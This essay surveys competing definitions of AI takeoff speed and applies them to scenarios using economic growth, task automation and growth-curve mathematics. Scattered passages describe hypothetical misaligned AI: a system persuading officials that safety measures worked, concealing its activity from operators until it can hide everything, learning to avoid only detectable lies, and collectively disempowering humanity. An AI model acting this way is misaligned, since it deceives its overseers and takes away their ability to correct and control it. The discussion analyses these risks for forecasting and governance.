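An economy's growth rate doesn't show how much of the work AI does. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann proposes measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from, say, 10% of global economic activity to 90%. To see whether the change is accelerating, he would compare the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. He suggests that the 50% point could also define human-level AI, though he admits this would be nonstandard.

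Baumann proposes measuring takeoff in economic or political time as well as calendar time, because the whole world may be changing much faster when it happens. In economic time, one doubling of world output counts as about 20 years, which he takes to be the current doubling time. A transition during which the economy quadruples therefore lasts about 40 years of economic time, even if it takes only five calendar years. Political time instead adjusts for changes in values and in the relative power of people and institutions, so ten years of political time contain ten times as much of this change as an average year does now.

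Economic time and political time are both hard to use as measures. Economic time stops making sense if the economy stagnates or shrinks. Political time has no obvious unit, and Baumann points out that it also depends on how social change accumulates. If social change is random instead of following a trend, a hundred years bring only ten times as much change as one year.

In economic time, the length of a takeoff depends heavily on whether AI adds to human work or replaces it. Suppose human output stays constant while AI output grows, and the human share of the total falls from 90% to 10%. The economy must then have grown ninefold, which is about 3.2 doublings, or 63 years of economic time, whether it takes three calendar years or thirty. If AI instead replaces people and total output stays the same, AI's share can go from 10% to 90% while no economic time passes. Baumann thought a takeoff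 could plausibly be quite fast by the calendar but much slower in economic or political time, which fits the case where AI adds to human work.

The share is hard to measure. Baumann excludes ordinary software and counts only systems that make autonomous decisions in some relevant sense. He concedes that it may be hard to separate human and machine contributions in complex systems, but thinks people can do so reasonably well by intuition. That seems too optimistic. If an accountant uses AI to finish ten times as many tax returns, one could credit the AI with 90% of the work, because most of the returns would not have been finished without it, or with almost nothing, because the accountant checks every return and makes the final decisions.

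Economists' published estimates of AI's future impact on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and many are hard to compare because they use different frameworks, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The paper's own model separates several things that Baumann's single percentage combines, including how widely people use AI, how much it helps with each task, and how far it automates work rather than assisting workers.

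AI might also be able to do jobs that no one uses it for. In such cases, Baumann would count the share of activity that AI could take over if people deployed it. This avoids mistaking a ban for a lack of ability, but one has to guess that share, whereas one might be able to observe how much AI is actually used.

### Could the important change come before growth?

Kokotajlo thinks output is the wrong measure of takeoff because it may rise too late. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's abilities would cause both that loss and faster growth, but he sees no reason why the two should happen at the same time. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design new products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run couldn't do that, but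 it might be able to control a political faction. An AI with bad goals might need to do even less, such as persuading officials that the safety measures had worked and that people who wanted more were paranoid.

Kokotajlo offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really take off until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500. At that rate, a population would multiply about 4,000 times in 6,000 years, while rough estimates of actual world population growth between 5000 BC and AD 1000 are closer to fiftyfold. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought.

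Kokotajlo's main argument doesn't depend on the example. In one world he describes, useful AI takes years to spread through the economy. Everyone has plenty of warning, but growth then jumps from 3% to 300% because much better AI arrives before the older products have had their effect. In another, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is so expensive that the economy takes four years to double and only later doubles in one. By Christiano's test, takeoff is fast in the gradual, widely anticipated case and slow in the sudden one. Christiano still expected growth to rise before the point of no return, partly because he thought companies would develop and deploy AI products much more quickly than earlier products. That forecast is reasonable, but it shows only that output will probably work as an indicator,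 and Kokotajlo's two worlds show how it could fail.

Yudkowsky went further in his discussion with Christiano, saying he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, without ever having a year of 3,000% growth. He thought laws and bureaucracy would keep AI out of most of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and the rest of the time is spent on approval, so designing it in an hour would barely help. He said that if governments cared that much about doubling output, they could open their borders and let people build houses. In his view, an AI trying to build houses would face the same rules as a person until it was powerful enough to ignore them.

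He also rejected Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, he said, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, so a small improvement can produce a large change in behaviour.

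Christiano answered that AI would become steadily more useful in each field, including AI research. At some point, people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people could alone. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, and the next doubling three months. He expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating research well before the end of this process, and total investment to reach trillions. Yudkowsky granted that spending hundreds of billions could add a similar amount to world output, but that is less than 1% of the total. Christiano accepted that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

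Regulation seems to explain slow growth in housing and medicine better than in chips and software, where companies can change their own methods without asking permission. Yudkowsky's scenario still exposes a flaw in the definition, which doesn't specify whether an AI killing everyone and consuming the solar system counts as output. If it does, Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, which would make this a fast takeoff. If it doesn't, output never doubles in a year, and the definition classifies even this extreme scenario as "no takeoff".

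### What goes in the basket

World output adds up cars, haircuts, software and everything else by price, so the choice of prices can decide whether growth looks sudden. An economy might spend $50 on things AI can make and $50 on things it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the old basket costs $55, and $100 buys about 1.8 baskets. If AI makes its half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50, and $100 buys almost two. Output measured this way would be only about 10% higher in the second case, even though the things AI makes are 1,000 times cheaper than in the first.

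*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about real GDP, which is output adjusted for price changes. When past output is valued at recent prices, it consists largely of things that are still expensive, such as real estate, and goods that have become very cheap hardly count. The post concludes that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because it would be calculated using prices from after the jump, when some goods would probably still be expensive.

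Readers pointed out that official statistics have changed to deal with this. The United States switched in 1996 to chain-weighting, which in effect uses every year as a base year. If people in the imaginary economy kept spending half their money on the goods AI can make, and so bought 10,000 times as many, a chained index would show output rising about a hundredfold, while the fixed basket shows it doubling. If people had little use for so many extra goods, they would spend less on them and the index would rise less, which seems right. Another reader defended real GDP, arguing that it correctly weights small changes by what people will pay for a little more of each good, although it can't measure how much better life has become since 1960.

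Chain-weighting weakens the objection considerably, but some awkward cases remain. One reader imagined a pill that gave people 30 more healthy years. If it sold very cheaply, it would add little to GDP and destroy much of the healthcare industry, so GDP figures might show a recession even though the pill was one of the best inventions in history. Christiano came to think that some reasonable measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how statisticians value AI research compared with other intellectual work.

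### One history under every definition

In one scenario, three laboratories stay level with one another for five years. AI improves in line with its past trend throughout, going from roughly human-level to strongly superintelligent over the fifth year. World output grows by 3%, 3%, 3%, 10% and then 110% in successive years. In a second scenario, AI develops in the same way but the economy responds earlier, so output grows by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and then 100%.

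| Definition | Growth of 3, 3, 3, 10, 110% | Growth of 10, 20, 30, 40, 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Not hard | Not hard |
| Hanson | Even progress across projects | Even progress across projects |
| Bostrom | Moderate | Moderate |
| Barnett | Continuous | Continuous |
| Sotala | Collective | Collective |
| Christiano | Fast | Slow |
| "No takeoff" (either threshold) | Does not apply | Does not apply |

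In the late-growth version, the economy grows by 20% in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff is fast in Christiano's sense. Growth from the second to the fifth year is 145%, but this doesn't make the takeoff slow, because the four-year interval must end before the doubling year begins. In the early-growth version, output rises by 140% in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow.

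The other definitions need more information. Drexler's depends on whether the laboratories were selling many specialised services or one general system. Kurzweil's requires a smooth exponential trend, and the event horizon depends on whether people's forecasts still worked. Goertzel's "semihard" is too vague to apply. Baumann's depends on AI's share of the economy. If that share was 10% at the start of the fifth year in the late-growth version, and human output then stayed constant while the economy kept growing at 110% a year, AI's share would reach 90% in about three calendar years, or 63 years of economic time.

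Even the two versions of Christiano's test classify the early-growth economy differently. Counted in whole years, the first two-year doubling of output occurs in years four and five. If output had been growing 3% a year before the scenario began, it would have risen by about 99% in the eight years before year four, just short of doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by the four-year and one-year test but narrowly fast by the eight-year and two-year test.

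The choice of definition also changes people's forecasts. Kokotajlo put the chance of a hard takeoff at 70% when he used what he called the intuitive meaning of takeoff speed. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 85% when "fast" meant that world output would not double in four years before it doubled in one.

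## How later writers used and revised the definitions

Most readers of Barnett's list came from forums where people were already arguing about takeoff. LessWrong lists ten posts and two comments that link to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, from Shah's newsletter in March 2020 to a post about digital minds in July 2024. Barnett linked to it himself in the preface to a series on economic growth. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker concerned with AI risk, linked to it in a 2021 essay on making the best of "the most important century". Links are weak evidence of influence, since a writer can link to the list without adopting any of its definitions.

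One of the ten posts, *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020), directly addresses Barnett's problem. It separates a sharp break in the curve of AI research progress from the steepness of the curve, and both from clock time. Suppose AI needs another 90 units of progress. Researchers who have always gained 90 units a year will finish in one year with no discontinuity. Researchers who jump from one unit a year to three produce a discontinuity but still need 30 years. A steep curve may also take longer than a shallow one if it has much further to climb.

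The larger revisions seem to have developed separately from Barnett's post. None of those described below is among the posts that link to it, and the most careful of them cites Bostrom and AI Impacts where it defines takeoff. Any resemblance to Barnett's list probably comes from shared sources.

### Separating the parts of a fast takeoff

In 2021, a project that included Manheim split the question of fast or slow takeoff into four questions. Will using AI to improve AI make capabilities grow explosively for a while? Will capabilities jump around human level for some other reason, such as spare computing power? How fast will the world economy grow once human-level AI is a mature technology? Will many comparable systems have the most advanced abilities, or only a few? The project drew a graph of how the answers depend on one another.

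Unlike Christiano's question, the economic question is about how fast the economy eventually grows. An economy could end up doubling every month with or without the gradual build-up that Christiano calls slow takeoff.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws finer distinctions. He treats takeoff as the transition from some level of AI to a much more capable and riskier level. It is fast if it happens very rapidly, and discontinuous if it happens much faster than some extrapolation from history would have predicted. It is concentrated if one actor, possibly an AI, ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. An intelligence explosion occurs when feedback from AI makes capabilities grow explosively, at least for a time. Carlsmith uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a particular system that repeatedly improves itself.

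Yudkowsky's hard takeoff combines several of these features. Carlsmith points out that a takeoff can be fast while staying on trend, with many evenly matched actors and without feedback driving it. He uses Bostrom's "hardware overhang" as an example of speed without feedback, since the computing power already exists when somebody finds software that can use it.

Carlsmith doesn't say what A and B are or how fast "very rapidly" is. A forecast would need those details, but his aim was to show that the danger doesn't depend on any of the five. Many AI systems with similar abilities could together leave people powerless. He notes that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single human or institution rules the world.

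He also doubted that a gradual takeoff would give people enough warning. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn only to avoid lies they would detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so visible failures may become rarer even if the underlying problem remains. People may also see a problem clearly without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse. These arguments are a good reply to Barnett's hope that, in a continuous takeoff, developers could deal with deceptive systems as they appeared.

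### What AI can do and what it changes

Tom Davidson wrote the Open Philanthropy report that measures takeoff as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do 100%. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", the growth of AI's abilities around AGI, from "impact takeoff", the growth of its effects on some part of the world.

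His 20% and 100% thresholds measure capabilities, because they count tasks that AI could "readily" automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. A task qualifies if organisations would profit from making the changes needed to automate it and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task.

Davidson admitted that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Reaching 5% might reflect a single success such as driverless vehicles, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion when he wrote, and about half of it went to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. He also considered timing the rise in economic growth from 5% to 30% a year, which would be easier to measure. But bottlenecks might hold growth back even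 as AI's abilities exploded, much as Kokotajlo feared.

Davidson's own forecasts show how much the choice of interval matters.

| Interval | Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|
| AI could readily automate 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | About 3 years |
| The same, counting only tasks in AI software and hardware research | About 5 years |
| AGI to AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Under 1 year |
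| People actually use AI for 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, if AI is aligned | About 10 years |

The research interval is longer because Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it can already do more than a fifth of those in AI research, so the research interval starts earlier. The interval after AGI resembles Bostrom's, although Davidson's superintelligence doesn't have to exceed all of humanity combined.

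If AI is aligned, he expects its impact to lag behind its ability, because businesses take years to adopt new technology, people whose jobs are at stake resist it, and almost everyone will be cautious about letting AI run a government. If AI is misaligned, he expects human decisions to limit its impact until the systems collectively realise that they could disempower humanity, after which the impact could arrive very suddenly.

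Davidson himself illustrates a weakness of the task measure. People may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that come nowhere near automating all of them. AI could similarly pass 20% through a series of narrow tools and then take decades to reach 100%. The measured takeoff would then include a long period that felt like ordinary progress.

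### The dispute over "slow"

The LessWrong writer Raemon long assumed that a "slow" takeoff was one that took more calendar time. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), Raemon complained that people use the word for smooth progress, which may well bring powerful AI sooner because AI helps to improve AI along the way. In a sharp takeoff, people don't seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or else "soft" and "hard", and thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had too many syllables to catch on.

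Raemon was especially worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and think they had plenty of time. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives a legal reason to share this worry. Courts in many jurisdictions interpret terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the expert meaning. A judge who read "slow takeoff" in a statute would be unlikely to know that Christiano's definition allows the world economy to double in a year.

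So Raemon was right about "slow", but "soft" and "hard" are not much better, since Yudkowsky and Baumann had already given them other meanings.

One reader replied that smoothness mattered less than the time between the first AI able to transform the world and AI that is generally and clearly superhuman. The reader imagined that the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train, while superintelligence takes 10^34. Developers would have to scale up training only a little more than threefold to get from one to the other, which might take a year. But both numbers are so large that the process might start late. Takeoff would then be smooth, short and a long way off, a combination that "slow" and "fast" can't express.

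The reader was tempted to use the terms "long duration" and "short duration" but admitted they were clumsy. Shortening them to "long takeoff" and "short takeoff" makes them sound too much like long and short timelines. Another commenter objected to every such pair, since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. This commenter usually named a starting point and an end point, then said how long the interval might last. That is less convenient than using an adjective, but it is the only proposal in the exchange that would let two people find out whether they disagree.

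### Laboratories, technology and milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study aimed largely at policymakers, contrasts Bostrom's definition with Christiano's. The same takeoff can be fast under one definition and slow under the other if capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the new systems. The study therefore uses "takeoff" for gains in capability and "diffusion" for their spread through the economy. Some people are particularly worried about rapid takeoff with slow diffusion, because outsiders might see very little until a company released what it had built.

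Sarma and colleagues also describe people who expect a decade or more to pass between AI that fully automates research and real superintelligence, because of limits on hardware, data or ideas. The term "slow takeoff" tends to obscure this view because it also covers Christiano's, even though he expects dramatic acceleration and these people expect those limits to prevent it.

The study gets Davidson's definition wrong. It says that he measures the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Readers would conclude that his three-year estimate begins at the point where it actually ends. (Language models did most of the drafting, under the direction of human researchers who checked it.)

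Another misreading appears in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, by Ajeya Cotra, an influential AI forecaster. She describes world output as the central measure in Davidson's work on takeoff speeds, but he had considered growth rates and chose a measure based on tasks instead.

Cotra herself proposes looking at physical technology. She takes the average pace of progress over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists. The unit resembles Grace's, but Cotra applies it to what AI produces instead of to AI itself.

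On the fast view, AI first improves itself for months while physical technology barely changes. It then produces, in months, weeks or days, technology that would have taken people centuries to invent. On the slow view, AI must automate factories and chip-making before the feedback becomes strong, so the change takes years and people see signs of it earlier. Cotra thinks many sceptics about AI risk expect no takeoff in this sense, even if they expect AGI soon.

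This measure shows why a short lead might matter so much. For a six-month lead in AI to become a 200-year lead in weapons, technology would have to advance by 400 years of ordinary progress per calendar year. At 20 years of progress per calendar year, the same lead would be worth only ten years. Cotra also notes that AI's abilities could grow rapidly but smoothly throughout a takeoff that feels abrupt to people outside AI companies. Her measure would be difficult to apply, though, because if batteries advanced by 40 years and spacecraft by two, somebody would have to decide how much each counts.

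The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, instead measures takeoff by AI's abilities, from an "Automated Coder" that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports that the group expects this to take 1.5 years at full speed. That doesn't necessarily make it a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense, because the period starts with the automation of one profession, and AI could beat every expert without exceeding humanity combined.

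Gan, an economist, uses this period to ask whether slowing down would make AI safer. Each month that a capable model is in the world adds some danger. Training a stronger model also adds danger, because nobody knows its properties, and the amount depends on how far capabilities advance. Spreading the same gains over more months increases the total danger of the first kind and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the time for safety research.

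In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety halves the danger every 2.9 months. Nobody has measured the real figure, so the safety benefit of an extra year is unknown.

### Faster than exponential

An intelligence explosion may sound like a single kind of event, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it could follow very different curves. A common model says that AI's capability, A, grows at the rate

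dA/dt = kA^r

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A grows to infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, with r = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, A reaches 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and goes to infinity as the time approaches one year.

Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. For example, if A grows at the rate A log A and starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is still finite on every date.

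Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely than a singularity, because each round of the feedback loop takes time. A person or an AI has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the gains.

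A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If one generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, they all finish within four years. The gain from each generation can shrink too, as long as the total gain still grows without limit. Ord doubts that anyone could keep shortening the generations like this. He considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle into a very fast exponential when generations could get no shorter, and finally level off.

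Ord corrects one of the older entries on Barnett's list. Barnett associates Kurzweil with smooth exponential curves, but according to Ord, Kurzweil thought the long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth, as in the A log A example. Kurzweil also thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely, even though he is associated with the word "singularity".

The shape of a growth curve doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts. A quantity that doubles every week grows only exponentially, but it increases by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. With r = 2, A grows faster than exponentially, but if the singularity were a century away, A would grow by only about 1% in the first year.

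Ord also uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly than Carlsmith does. He includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, while Carlsmith looks for a single system that keeps improving itself. Ord can therefore say that it has begun while Carlsmith can say that it hasn't.

### What evidence would count

Sarma and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human professional would need. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. A steady trend like this fits Barnett's continuous takeoff, and a sudden departure from it would count against a continuous takeoff. The trend can't be used to apply Christiano's test, which needs figures for world output.

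The measure could also mislead anyone looking for a singularity. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. Similarly, an AI that is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test could have an infinite task length and still be bad at learning new skills.

Suppose evaluators found that one company's models were improving twice as fast as two years earlier. This would be evidence of a break in the trend. It would bear on locality only if someone had also measured the company's rivals. It would bear on takeoff time as Bostrom or Davidson defines it only if people could agree whether AI had reached the starting point in that definition. Even a finding that AI now does most of the company's research would be hard to interpret because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the extra automation might be needed just to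 keep progress at its old pace.

The companies hold most of the best evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that they should share data with regulators or independent evaluators on how much AI contributes to their research. Ord would consider also requiring the companies to report their generation times.
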